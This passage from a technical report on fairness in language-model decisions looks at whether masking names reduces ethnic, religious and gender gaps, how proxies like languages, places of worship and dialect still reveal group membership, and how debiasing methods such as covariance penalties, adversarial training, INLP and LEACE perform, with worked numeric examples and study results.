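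The race result is therefore a reason not to assume that deleting first names closes a racial gap. It is much weaker evidence about removing full names from a model that reacts strongly to them. Scrubbing clearly helped with gender, but the model still tended to do worse for whichever sex was less common in an occupation. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest model, scrubbing reduced the correlation between women's share of an occupation and their advantage in true positive rate only from 0.85 to 0.74, partly because other words still revealed people's gender.

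### Court judgments and other tests of accuracy

In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) measured how masking affects accuracy in a legal task. Using about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they trained models to predict from the facts whether the court had found a violation. They then masked every named entity, including people, places and organizations, and retrained and retested the models.

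F1 fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points in three of the four useful models, differences that are small or within the variation between runs. In the best model, which was based on BERT, it fell from 82.0% to 80.1%. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that this model had been relying on demographic information. The drop could also come from losing place names, since where something happened may be relevant to whether the state violated someone's rights. In a case about police officers who beat a man, another of their models put weight on "Kharkiv" and "District Police Station". The experiment can't separate the effect of masking places from that of masking personal names.

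The masking was probably also incomplete. Chalkidis and colleagues used spaCy, and a later version of it found only 63% of the names in Xiao and colleagues' clinical notes, though those are a very different kind of text. Chalkidis and colleagues also didn't compare results between groups of applicants, so their study shows how masking affected accuracy but not whether it made the predictions fairer.

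Later work also suggests that the loss of accuracy from masking names depends on the task. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) trained models to classify sentiment after replacing names with numbered placeholders or substitutes. The methods gave similar results, presumably because words like "excellent" and "terrible" matter more to sentiment than names do. However, *Cloaked Classifiers* (2024) cites a 2019 study in which small changes in anonymization significantly affected sentiment results, as well as 2022 work on clinical text that found no significant change.

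No published study appears to have masked names in a text model and then measured the gap between religious groups. Romanov and colleagues had no data on religion, and Girhepuje and colleagues didn't try masking in their bail model. The race result from the biographies is a poor guide to religion in India, because names there separate Muslims from non-Muslims much more sharply than American names separate races. An Indian model might therefore depend more on names, and masking them might reduce the gap more. But other words can also hint at religion. Deleting "Mohammad" from one of the bail cases would have left "cow slaughter" among the keywords.

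### Anonymous applications and human reviewers

Employers and governments have tested masking names on people for much longer than on models, and in some trials it hurt the applicants it was meant to help.

France's public employment service randomly assigned firms that agreed to take part in a trial to receive either ordinary résumés or résumés with identifying details removed. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) found that these firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous. The government abandoned the policy in 2015, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France*, an account by the research network J-PAL.

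One of the two explanations Behaghel and colleagues offer is that participation was voluntary. The firms that joined tended to hire more minority candidates already, so anonymity took away an advantage those candidates had. The trial can't show what would have happened at firms that discriminate and chose not to join.

Masking names can also widen a disparity when a name softens the effect of a weakness elsewhere in a résumé. A recruiter might deduct 10 points for a long period without work, but only 4 if a foreign name suggests that the applicant had a harder time finding a job. Suppose 40% of minority applicants and 20% of other applicants have such a period. With names visible, the average deduction is 1.6 points for minority applicants and 2 for the rest. With names masked, the recruiter deducts 10 points for every such period, so the average rises to 4 for minority applicants and stays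 at 2 for the rest. Applying the same rule to everyone has turned a 0.4-point advantage for minority applicants into a 2-point disadvantage. A model could learn a similar adjustment from a recruiter's past decisions, and masking names would remove it too.

*Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which more than 2,100 Australian public servants each chose five of 16 fictional candidates for a senior job. Some participants saw CVs with names, and others saw the same CVs identified only by number. Naming the candidates made women 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted and men 3.2% less likely. It made minority men 5.8% more likely to be shortlisted and minority women 8.6% more likely. Hiscox and colleagues concluded that anonymous applications could set back efforts to increase diversity.

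The evidence on ethnic names is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Among the individual minority candidates, only an Indigenous woman had a statistically significant advantage, and her CV identified her as Indigenous through a ticked box. The results for the Indian, Chinese and Middle Eastern names could be due to chance. The participants also knew they were in a study with no real job at stake, although excluding the few who guessed the study's purpose didn't change the results.

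*Anonymous job applications in Europe* describes a trial in Gothenburg, Sweden, between 2004 and 2006, in which anonymous applications raised the chance of an interview for women and for people of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but migrants did not. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* explains that employers learn who the candidates are by the interview at the latest, so masking may only postpone discrimination. An employer who masks names for a screening model and then gives the shortlist to a manager faces the same risk.

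Human reviewers may also guess which group a person with a masked name belongs to. Walia and colleagues point out that a prosecutor in a county where most defendants come from a disadvantaged group might assume that every anonymous defendant does, and treat them all more harshly. They have finished a randomized trial of how masking affects charging decisions but have not yet reported its results.

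The French and Australian trials both show that masking removes favorable treatment as well as unfavorable treatment. The same applies to language models. In Gao and colleagues' audit, masking would have removed a disadvantage for Black applicants with GPT-3.5 but an advantage with GLM-5.1.

Masking may still be worthwhile when a model favors neither group overall. It would stop names from changing individual decisions, as they did with GPT-5.4-mini, even if the difference between the groups did not change.

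### Accuracy when past decisions were biased

The simple argument for masking is based on the assumption that the labels used to measure accuracy are fair. If those labels come from biased decisions, a model can lose measured accuracy while getting better at the real task, or gain measured accuracy while getting worse at it.

In a hypothetical example, 30% of the loan applicants in each of two groups, A and B, are strong, 20% are adequate and 50% are weak. All but the weak applicants would repay. Loan officers approved strong applicants from both groups but adequate ones only from group A. A developer trains one model on these decisions with the applicants' names, which reveal their group, and another without the names.

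The model with names reproduces the officers' decisions exactly. The masked model can't distinguish group A's adequate applicants from group B's, so it gives them all the decision the officers made more often. If group A has 200 applicants and group B has 100, the officers approved 40 of the 60 adequate applicants, and the masked model approves all 60. If the group sizes are swapped, the officers approved 20 of the 60, and the masked model rejects all 60.

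| Larger group | Model | Agrees with past decisions | Correct about repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | With names | 100% | 93.3% |
| A | Masked | 93.3% | 100% |
| B | With names | 100% | 86.7% |
| B | Masked | 93.3% | 80% |

Measured against past decisions, masking lowers accuracy by 6.7 points in both cases, and in both it closes the gap between the groups. When group A is larger, the masked model is better at finding people who will repay, because it extends the officers' fair treatment of group A to group B. When group B is larger, it extends their unfair treatment of group B to group A and refuses 20 more people who would have repaid. A developer who had only the past decisions couldn't tell from the accuracy figures which case applied.

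The problem is smaller for the biographies, because their labels record the job each person said they had, not a recruiter's opinion of them. Scrubbing barely reduced accuracy there, which is good evidence that first names and pronouns weren't needed to recognize an occupation. Chalkidis and colleagues' labels are the court's own rulings. If the court had treated similar complaints differently depending on who brought them, some of the accuracy would have been lost because the model stopped reproducing that bias, but we can't tell from the data whether the court did so.

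Labels that record later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, avoid part of this difficulty. But a lender sees repayment only from people it lent to, so it never learns whether the adequate applicants it rejected from group B would have repaid.

### When the task needs a name

Some tasks depend on names. A bank needs an applicant's name to find their credit history, and a court needs to know which witness said what. A toxicity classifier has to distinguish a comment that compares someone to Hitler from one that compares them to Gandhi.

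In the first two cases, though, the task requires knowing who a person is, not what their name suggests about them. One program can use the name to fetch the credit history, and another can score the history without the name. Numbered placeholders can distinguish two witnesses. Masking has to happen before any model summarizes or judges the text, as Nghiem and colleagues' experiment showed.

Names are also useful for checking the results. An employer that deletes them, and has no other record of applicants' ethnicity or religion, can't estimate whether its masked model selects one group more often than another. It can avoid this by storing the names separately for auditors and keeping them out of the model's input.

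## What still reveals ethnicity and religion after names are removed

A loan application with the name masked may still list the applicant's languages, their old school and the temple where they volunteer. Each detail may be only a weak clue to ethnicity or religion, but several together can be strong evidence.

### How weak clues add up

The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how common the clue is in one group divided by how common it is in another. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B attended a certain kind of school, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

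odds after the clues = odds before × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 × …

Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants belong to group A and 80% to group B. Before anyone reads a file, the odds that an applicant belongs to group A are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The table adds four clues one at a time.

| Clue added | Likelihood ratio | Odds of group A | Probability of group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 20% |
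| School | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Neighborhood | 2.5 | 1.88 | 65% |
| Second language | 2 | 3.75 | 79% |
| Volunteering | 2 | 7.5 | 88% |

No clue alone could raise the probability above 43%, but together they raise it to 88%. A logistic regression combines clues in much the same way, because adding a weight to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds by a ratio.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent within each group, which is rarely true of a school and a neighborhood. If pupils of the school were equally likely to live in the neighborhood whatever their group, the address would add no information, and the final probability would be 75%. The absence of a clue is also evidence, so someone who did not attend the school is slightly less likely to belong to group A, at 16% instead of 20%.

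### Which clues remain

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on fictional Singapore résumés that had cultural details but no names. Several examples below come from those résumés.

| Kind of clue | Example | What it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Tamil or Malay listed beside English | Ethnicity, and often religion |
| Place | A home address or neighborhood | Ethnicity or religion, where groups live apart |
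| School | A historically Black college in the United States | Race |
| Association | A Malay cultural society | Ethnicity |
| Place of worship | Directing traffic at a mosque | Religion |
| Festival | Crowd control at Thaipusam, a Hindu festival | Religion and ethnicity |
| Style | African American English | Race |

*HireWatch* (2026), a study of whether language models comply with American employment law, quotes EEOC guidance that most employers should not ask where or when applicants worship, or which religious holidays they observe. The guidance also advises against requesting references from a priest, rabbi or imam. But applicants can reveal their religion without being asked, for example by listing volunteer work at a mosque.

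Style is probably the hardest clue to mask because it runs through the whole text. Dialect may also affect a model's output even when nobody asks about the writer's race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that recent models openly associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant", but associated text in African American English with words such as "lazy". Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found a similar pattern in judgments about housing. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than Standard American English. The stereotypes differed by dialect, so the models were not simply penalizing nonstandard grammar.

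*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that these gaps were larger when a model compared two texts than when it judged each one separately.

### Cultural details on Singapore résumés

Tan and colleagues collected 100 job descriptions and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each. They then made 40 more versions of each résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The section suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, with five versions for each of the eight groups. Everything else stayed the same. They tested 18 models on the resulting 4,100 résumés, including the originals.

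When the researchers asked models to guess ethnicity, F1 was between 92.5% and 99.7%. They told the models to make their best guess from stereotypes, so these scores measure what a model can infer when asked. The researchers then removed the clues in stages. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Clues left on the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 97.2% | 98.0% |
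| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 97–99% | 86.1% |
| Languages, activities | about 97–99% | 77.4% |
| Languages | about 97–99% | 47.4% |
| None | 13.0% | 47.2% |

The gender column shows that weak clues add up, as each additional kind of clue made the guesses more accurate. The ethnicity column shows that languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that the other clues were too weak to do so. Chen and Xiao (2026) point out in *Beyond the Name* that languages were always removed last, so the experiment never tested the other clues without them. The 13.0% is the score on résumés with no cultural details.

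The details also affected hiring decisions. In one test, models compared each version with the original résumé, which lacked the extra section, and could choose either one or call a tie. The average win rates below are for the 50 jobs in gender-balanced occupations and count a tie as half a win.

| Group suggested | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 64.8% |
| Caucasian | 60.8% |
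| Malay | 59.3% |
| Indian | 58.0% |

The extra section helped every group, since each did better than 50%, but it helped Chinese applicants most. In the corresponding test across all 100 jobs, the gap between the best- and worst-treated of the eight groups averaged 6.5 points.

When models instead scored résumés one at a time from 1 to 100, Chinese men again ranked highest on average and Malay women lowest. The ranking measured how often each group got the top score for a job, so a one-point difference could change it. The scores themselves differed little; when models gave scores without explanations, each group's average was within 2.3% of the model's overall average.

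To check whether some activities had simply seemed more useful for a job than others, the researchers gave four models résumés that differed from the originals only by a line listing languages. The Chinese versions won most often in all four models, although the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 13.3 in another. Activities and hobbies therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the models may have treated Mandarin as useful at work because about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, even though none of the job descriptions required Mandarin.

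The study also can't separate ethnicity from religion. Several Malay and Indian versions mentioned volunteering at a mosque or temple, while none of the Chinese or Caucasian ones mentioned religion. Some of the difference found with the full résumés could therefore be a reaction to Islam or Hinduism, or to any sign of religious activity.

### When every résumé lists only English

Chen and Xiao tested whether models could still infer ethnicity from résumés that listed English as the only language. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. One version had no cultural clues, and the other 30 suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through community work, activities and interests. The clues came in three strengths, which the researchers called explicit, community and subtle.

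Nine open models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were right every time when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues the rate ranged from 8.6% for the worst model to 69.0% for the best. Random guessing among the five backgrounds would be right 20% of the time, but a model could score lower by favoring the wrong background or answering that it couldn't tell.

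The 75.7% average depends on the mix of clues. A third of the résumés with clues had explicit ones, which implies an average of about 64% for those with only subtle clues. A test with only explicit clues would have made all nine models look equally good at inferring ethnicity.

The hiring results depended heavily on whether models could declare a tie. When they had to choose, they selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, far below the four-fifths threshold. The disparity vanished when the researchers allowed ties, and seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time in comparisons with résumés that lacked the extra section. When forced to choose, models mostly picked whichever applicant came first, a problem that also affected other audits.

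Résumés with extra text also tended to win the forced choices. Those with an added section containing no ethnic clues won 64.8% of comparisons against a résumé without one, while those with a section that suggested a background won between 58.8% and 63.4%. A similar preference for extra text could explain why every group in Singapore beat the original résumé, but not why some groups won more often than others.

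When the models scored applicants from 0 to 100, the researchers could rule out a shared difference of 0.13 points or more between minority and Anglo applicants. This is strong evidence against a general penalty in these models, but different models could still have opposite preferences that cancel out. The yes-or-no shortlisting decisions are less informative because most models accepted everyone and so could not show a disparity.

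### When a model writes the résumé

Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumés, and the model may choose different words depending on the applicant's name. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested whether those words reveal the applicant's ethnicity or gender after the name is removed.

Researchers paired each of 30 anonymous questionnaires from a German job-matching service with 40 names, half German and half Turkish. Each language model then wrote a German résumé for every pair, 1,200 in all. The researchers deleted the names and contact details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. They then trained a logistic regression on word counts to predict whether the model had been given a German or a Turkish name. The table shows the regression's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

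| Model that wrote the résumés | Ethnicity AUC | Gender AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.499 | 0.900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.540 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.503 | 0.754 |

The highest ethnicity AUC, 0.579, came from a larger Qwen model. Gender was much easier to recover, mainly because of near-synonyms for "specialist". Models used the neutral word *Fachkraft* more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini preferred *Fachmann* and Gemini preferred *Profi*. Neither the applicants nor the researchers had introduced this difference.

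Real résumés from Turkish Germans may still reveal ethnicity after names are removed, since an applicant might mention a Turkish school or a mosque association. The ethnicity result doesn't rule this out. The German and Turkish versions came from the same questionnaires, so the test could detect only what the model added because of the name. Occasionally the model added something obvious, such as "Türkisch (Muttersprache)", or "Turkish (mother tongue)".

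The classifier may also have missed some clues. It used only single words, excluded any that appeared in fewer than ten résumés, and favored the simplest formula that performed nearly as well as the best one. For ethnicity, it used at most two or three words on average. A language model that processes whole phrases might have done better.

### Why the results differ

| | Tan and colleagues | Chen and Xiao | Leininger and colleagues |
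|---|---|---|---|
| Who added the clues | Researchers | Researchers | Language models, in response to a name |
| Languages listed | Different for each group | English only | Mostly the same for both groups |
| What guessed ethnicity | Language models | Language models | Word-count classifier |
| Ethnicity recovered | F1 of 92.5–99.7% | 75.7% overall, 8.6–69.0% with subtle clues | AUC of 0.50–0.58 |
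| Difference in outcomes | 6.5 points in win rate | Under 0.13 points out of 100 in scores | Not tested |

The differences in recoverability mostly reflect how much identifying information the researchers put into the résumés. In Singapore, nearly every résumé listed a language closely tied to one group. The Australian résumés had no such clue, but a third of them contained explicit signs of ethnicity. In Germany, the researchers added only a name, which they later removed. The figures also use different measures (F1, the share of correct guesses and AUC), so they can't be compared directly.

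The disagreement about outcomes is harder to explain. Banning ties produced the large disparity in Australia, but it can't explain the one in Singapore, where models could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while Chen and Xiao tested only open ones. The Singapore résumés also varied in languages, which alone changed the results in the four models tested. Testing the same models on both sets of résumés would show how much each difference matters.

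### Clues in real documents

Clues planted by researchers may be stronger than those in ordinary documents. Tan and colleagues say their results measure how models respond to conspicuous cultural details and may not apply to subtler ones. They also added clues to every résumé except the originals, while many real applicants leave out hobbies and volunteering.

How often a clue appears matters as much as how strong it is. Suppose 10% of Muslim applicants mention a mosque and nobody else does. The clue identifies those applicants with certainty, but a classifier using only this clue would have an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A classifier can therefore score close to chance even when the text makes a few people's religion obvious.

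Real documents suggest that clues other than names still reveal a good deal about race. Walia and colleagues studied 1,445 American police reports that recorded the race of the person arrested. A language model rated how strongly each kind of information in a report, including names, places, language, clothing and religious practices, suggested that the person was not white. The researchers trained classifiers on different sets of these ratings and measured how well each classifier ranked cases within the same county.

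| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 |
| Without names, explicit mentions of race or skin color | 0.702 |
| Also without locations, hairstyle or eye color | 0.627 |
| Only the county's population, the alleged offense and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

The second row corresponds to California's masking rule. Even if the masking worked perfectly, over half of the signal above the last row would remain. Removing locations and the extra physical details cut what was left by 43.1%. The researchers removed ratings from the classifier instead of rerunning the test on masked reports, so the figures assume the masking software misses nothing.

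Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from 801 real applications for teaching jobs, but a classifier could still predict the applicants' race quite accurately. They suggest that dialect could be one remaining clue.

An earlier study, *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022), found similar clues in medicine. The researchers trained classifiers to tell Black patients from white ones using nurses' notes from hospitals in Boston and New York. They first removed words that stated the patient's race and, from the New York notes, neighborhoods and other local clues. The Boston notes had already been stripped of identifying details. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. In Boston, it still reached 0.73 after the researchers removed the 25 most revealing words for each race.

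Some of these words described illnesses that are more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease. Others may reflect differences in care. For example, notes about white patients mentioned bruising and redness more often, perhaps because nurses were more likely to miss these signs on darker skin. In New York, "baptist" and "bible" indicated Black patients, while "kosher" and "hebrew" indicated white ones. Those words reveal religion more directly than race, but none of the studies in this section tried to predict religion.

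Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess patients' race from ten notes each. They chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had gotten wrong and two on which it was unsure. The doctors were right 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that people can't detect what the classifier can, but the model would also have scored about 50% on those notes, so the test doesn't show that it was better than the doctors.

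### From recovering a group to treating it differently

Adam and colleagues ran a simulation to show how the remaining clues could cause harm. They took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients and randomly assigned half of the patients an invented condition that called for treatment. They then invented biased treatment decisions, and in one version 80% of the white patients with the condition received treatment, compared with 70% of the Black patients with it. A model trained on these decisions saw the notes and whether each patient had the condition, but not the patient's race.

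Removing explicit mentions of race reduced the disparity, but the model still recommended treatment less often for Black patients. A 10-point gap in the invented decisions shrank to about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap shrank to nearly 10. Because the condition was random, only words that correlated with race could have carried the bias into the model.

The researchers built a bias into the simulation for the model to learn. By contrast, Chen and Xiao's models could usually identify an applicant's background, but it barely affected the scores they gave. Leininger and colleagues likewise warn that being able to recover such information makes discrimination possible but isn't evidence that it has occurred.

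A gap between groups that remains after masking doesn't prove that the model is using other clues about race. When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 masked applications, the differences in selection rates between groups changed little. The model could have responded to the remaining clues, but the applicants may also have differed in experience or in how well they answered the interview questions.

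A model can also disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it. If it deducts points for volunteering at a mosque, most of the people who lose points will be Muslim. An employer could remove the volunteering section, but it may contain relevant experience. Chen and Xiao note that software can easily delete a separate list of languages, but removing clues from ordinary sentences means cutting whole passages. Walia and colleagues argue that prosecutors should see a witness's words as spoken, even if the dialect suggests the speaker's race. Some debiasing methods instead leave the text alone and try to erase the group information inside the model.

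A tester can check whether a clue affects a prediction by swapping it, as they would a name. For example, they can replace a mosque with a church or a secular charity while keeping the volunteer's duties the same. Clues that have little effect separately may matter together, so the tester should also change several at once.

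## Debiasing methods that act on the model

Developers can leave names and other clues in a text and change how the model uses them by altering its training, its internal numbers or its instructions.

### Penalizing links between names and predictions

Romanov and colleagues ran their biography experiment mainly to test a new training method that requires people's names but not their race, sex or religion. The results given earlier in this report are those without debiasing.

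Training normally adjusts a model to minimize its loss, L, a number that rises as predictions get worse. The researchers added a penalty:

total loss = L + λ × penalty

A larger λ gives the penalty more weight. To calculate the penalty, they represented each person by the average of the embeddings of their first and last names. For each occupation, they then measured how the model's confidence varied with the name:

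covariance = average of [(p − average p) × (n − average n)]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a person's true occupation, n is the name embedding, and the averages cover everyone in that occupation. Since n is a vector, the covariance is also a vector. The penalty is this vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), averaged over all occupations.

Suppose n is a single number, 1 for two surgeons and −1 for two others. If the model gives the first pair a probability of 0.8 and the second pair 0.6, the average probability is 0.7. Each surgeon then contributes 0.1, so the covariance, which is the average contribution, is also 0.1. Training can reduce it by bringing the four probabilities closer together. The calculation includes only surgeons, so the method targets something close to the true positive rate gap. It doesn't penalize a model for predicting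 "surgeon" more often for men if more of the men are surgeons.

Another version of the method sorts the names into clusters with similar embeddings. For each occupation, the penalty is the squared difference in average probability between two clusters, averaged over all pairs of clusters. With the two pairs of surgeons as clusters, it would be (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04. This version can detect patterns that the covariance misses. If surgeons with name numbers of −1, 0 and 1 received probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, the covariance would be zero, but the cluster penalty would be above zero if the three surgeons were in separate clusters.

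The cluster version can help only groups that the clusters separate. Swinger and colleagues' clusters put Rohan, usually a Hindu name, together with Kamal and Maryam. A penalty based on those clusters would do little to reduce a gap between Hindus and Muslims.

Both versions use names only to calculate the penalty during training. The finished model predicts from the text alone, so an employer can use it without collecting names or guessing anyone's group. The penalty also helps people whose names reveal little about their group. If training reduces the weight the model puts on "softball" when it predicts whether someone is a software engineer, a woman named Alex benefits as much as a woman named Nancy.

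### Large gains on income data, small ones on biographies

Romanov and colleagues also tried the method on a model that used tabular data, such as age, race and sex, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table below shows the results with λ set to 2. As before, the combined gaps give large differences more weight.

| Data | Penalty | Balanced true positive rate | Combined race gap | Combined gender gap |
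|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.5% | 12.0 points | 29.9 points |
| Income | Cluster | 79.3% | 8.5 | 25.9 |
| Income | Covariance | 79.0% | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Biographies | None | 78.8% | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Biographies | Cluster | 78.1% | 4.7 | 16.5 |
| Biographies | Covariance | 77.9% | 4.8 | 16.9 |
| Scrubbed biographies | None | 78.5% | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Scrubbed biographies | Cluster | 77.8% | 4.6 | 11.2 |
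| Scrubbed biographies | Covariance | 77.5% | 4.6 | 10.8 |

On the income data, the covariance penalty cut the race gap by a third and lowered the balanced true positive rate by half a point. Raising the penalty weight λ to 6 cut the race gap to 3.8 points and the gender gap to 4.6, but lowered the balanced rate by 7.3%. Closing the gender gap entirely would have reduced the balanced rate to 50%, no better than guessing between two classes.

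But the income data made the task unusually easy. It had columns for race and sex but no names, so the researchers invented names to match those columns. Because the names matched the race and sex labels perfectly, the model could reduce the penalty largely by putting less weight on a few columns. Romanov and colleagues don't report how much deleting the columns would have achieved.

The biographies contained more than 11,000 different words, many of which could hint at race or sex. With so many weights to adjust, the model could lower the penalty on its training data without becoming fairer to new people. For example, the combined gender gap with the cluster penalty was 5 points on the training data but 11.2 on new scrubbed biographies.

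According to the paper's abstract, both versions reduced race and gender bias on the biographies with "almost no reduction" in the true positive rate. This is accurate but misleading, because the bias hardly fell either. Across all the settings tested on the original biographies, the race gap fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points and the balanced rate by 0.3 to 0.9. These small improvements in the race gap could be due to chance, as could the effect of scrubbing. Deleting first names and pronouns reduced the gender gap far more than either penalty did. The large improvements were on the income data, which contained no text.

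### Training on name-swapped copies

A developer can also copy each training document, replace the name with one from another group, keep the label, and add the copy to the training data. In the earlier lending example, the lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B, although their files were identical. With the copies added, each group's names appear on 2,000 files, 1,050 of them labeled "approved". The approval rate is 52.5% for both groups, so a logistic regression learns a weight of zero for the name.

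Masking the names before training would produce the same predictions here. Unlike masking, swapping keeps names in the texts, so the model can still learn to tell two people apart in a witness statement. But each copy also keeps the applicant's school, neighborhood and languages, and the model can still learn to prefer one group from these details. Swapping also doesn't directly train the model on names that the developer leaves out.

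In two experiments described earlier, a similar approach narrowed the racial gap in Xiao and colleagues' name-detection tool but did little for An and Rudinger's BERT model. The tool may have been trained on too few names from some groups, which new examples could fix, while BERT's associations seem to have come mainly from pretraining. Neither experiment involved decisions about applicants.

### Training against an adversary

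Adversarial training tries to remove group information from a model's internal numbers. Elazar and Goldberg tried it in their tweet experiment. While an encoder (the network that condenses each tweet into a list of numbers) and a classifier learned to predict sentiment, an adversary used the encoder's output to predict the author's race. Training adjusted them toward opposite goals:

adversary: minimize the error in predicting race

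encoder and classifier: minimize the error in predicting sentiment − λ × the adversary's error

At each training step, the software calculates how to change the encoder to help the adversary, then makes the opposite change, scaled by λ. If this works perfectly, the encoder's output contains no information about race.

The adversarial training seemed to work, because the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the same as guessing. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design and data as the adversary, to predict race from the encoder's output. The new classifier was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

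| Training | Sentiment accuracy | New classifier's accuracy on race |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| One adversary | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Five adversaries | 63.8% | 54.8% |

One likely reason is that the encoder only had to defeat the adversary it trained with, so a new classifier could find patterns the adversary had missed. Strengthening the adversary did not solve this. With λ at 5, sentiment accuracy fell to 50%, and with ten adversaries the researchers couldn't train the model at all.

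Elazar and Goldberg also looked at tweets for which the new classifiers consistently guessed race correctly. These tweets tended to use rarer words than the others, perhaps because those words appeared too seldom for training to change their embeddings. Training could leave the embeddings of rare names unchanged for the same reason, and some groups have more rare names than others. But Elazar and Goldberg studied dialect rather than names, and they measured how well a classifier could recover race, not the gap in results between groups.

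### Linear erasure in two dimensions

Linear erasure starts from a finished model and removes the directions in its internal numbers that distinguish the groups. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the model's internal numbers. Its weights define a direction.
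2. Remove the part of each text's representation that lies along this direction, so that the classifier gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.
4. Retrain the model's final layer for its original task.

A simple example shows what one round does. Suppose a model represents each applicant by two numbers, which give a position on a graph.

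| Applicant | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | A | (3, −2) | (2, −2) |
| 3 | B | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 4 | B | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |

Before the change, a vertical line at 2 separates the groups perfectly. Removing the horizontal differences moves everyone onto that line. (INLP would move them to 0 instead of 2, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Both groups now have the same average position, (2, 0), and a logistic regression trained to predict the group would give all four applicants the same score.

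*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that if the groups have the same average, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower loss than one that ignores the text, for any of the standard training losses. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can. The paper's method, also called LEACE, calculates the smallest change that makes the averages equal. It needs no repeated rounds, and with two groups it removes only one direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already found that removing a single well-chosen direction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

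A nonlinear rule can still easily sort the four applicants by group, because those in group A are 2 units from the center of the line and those in group B are 1 unit from it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in which a curved boundary separates two groups after LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same problem in real word embeddings. INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

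Linear erasure also doesn't guarantee equal decisions. If an employer selects everyone whose second number is above 1.5, half of group A passes and nobody in group B does, even though the groups have the same average.

### How linear erasure affects group gaps

Both INLP and LEACE reduced the gender gap on De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, although names and pronouns remained in the text.

| Method | Text representation | Accuracy, before and after | Combined gender gap, before and after |
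|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 points |
| INLP | Word embeddings | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 |
| INLP | BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 |
| LEACE | BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 |
| LEACE, then retrained classifier | BERT | 79.3% → 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 |

As the last row shows, most of the gender gap came back when Belrose and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier on the numbers after erasure, though accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

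A likely reason is that LEACE equalizes the averages of men and women over the whole dataset, not within each occupation. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, a classifier might still tell male nurses from female ones. They therefore trained each INLP classifier on people in a single, randomly chosen occupation. This may explain why their gap stayed low even though they retrained the final layer. But for BERT they used 300 classifiers, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

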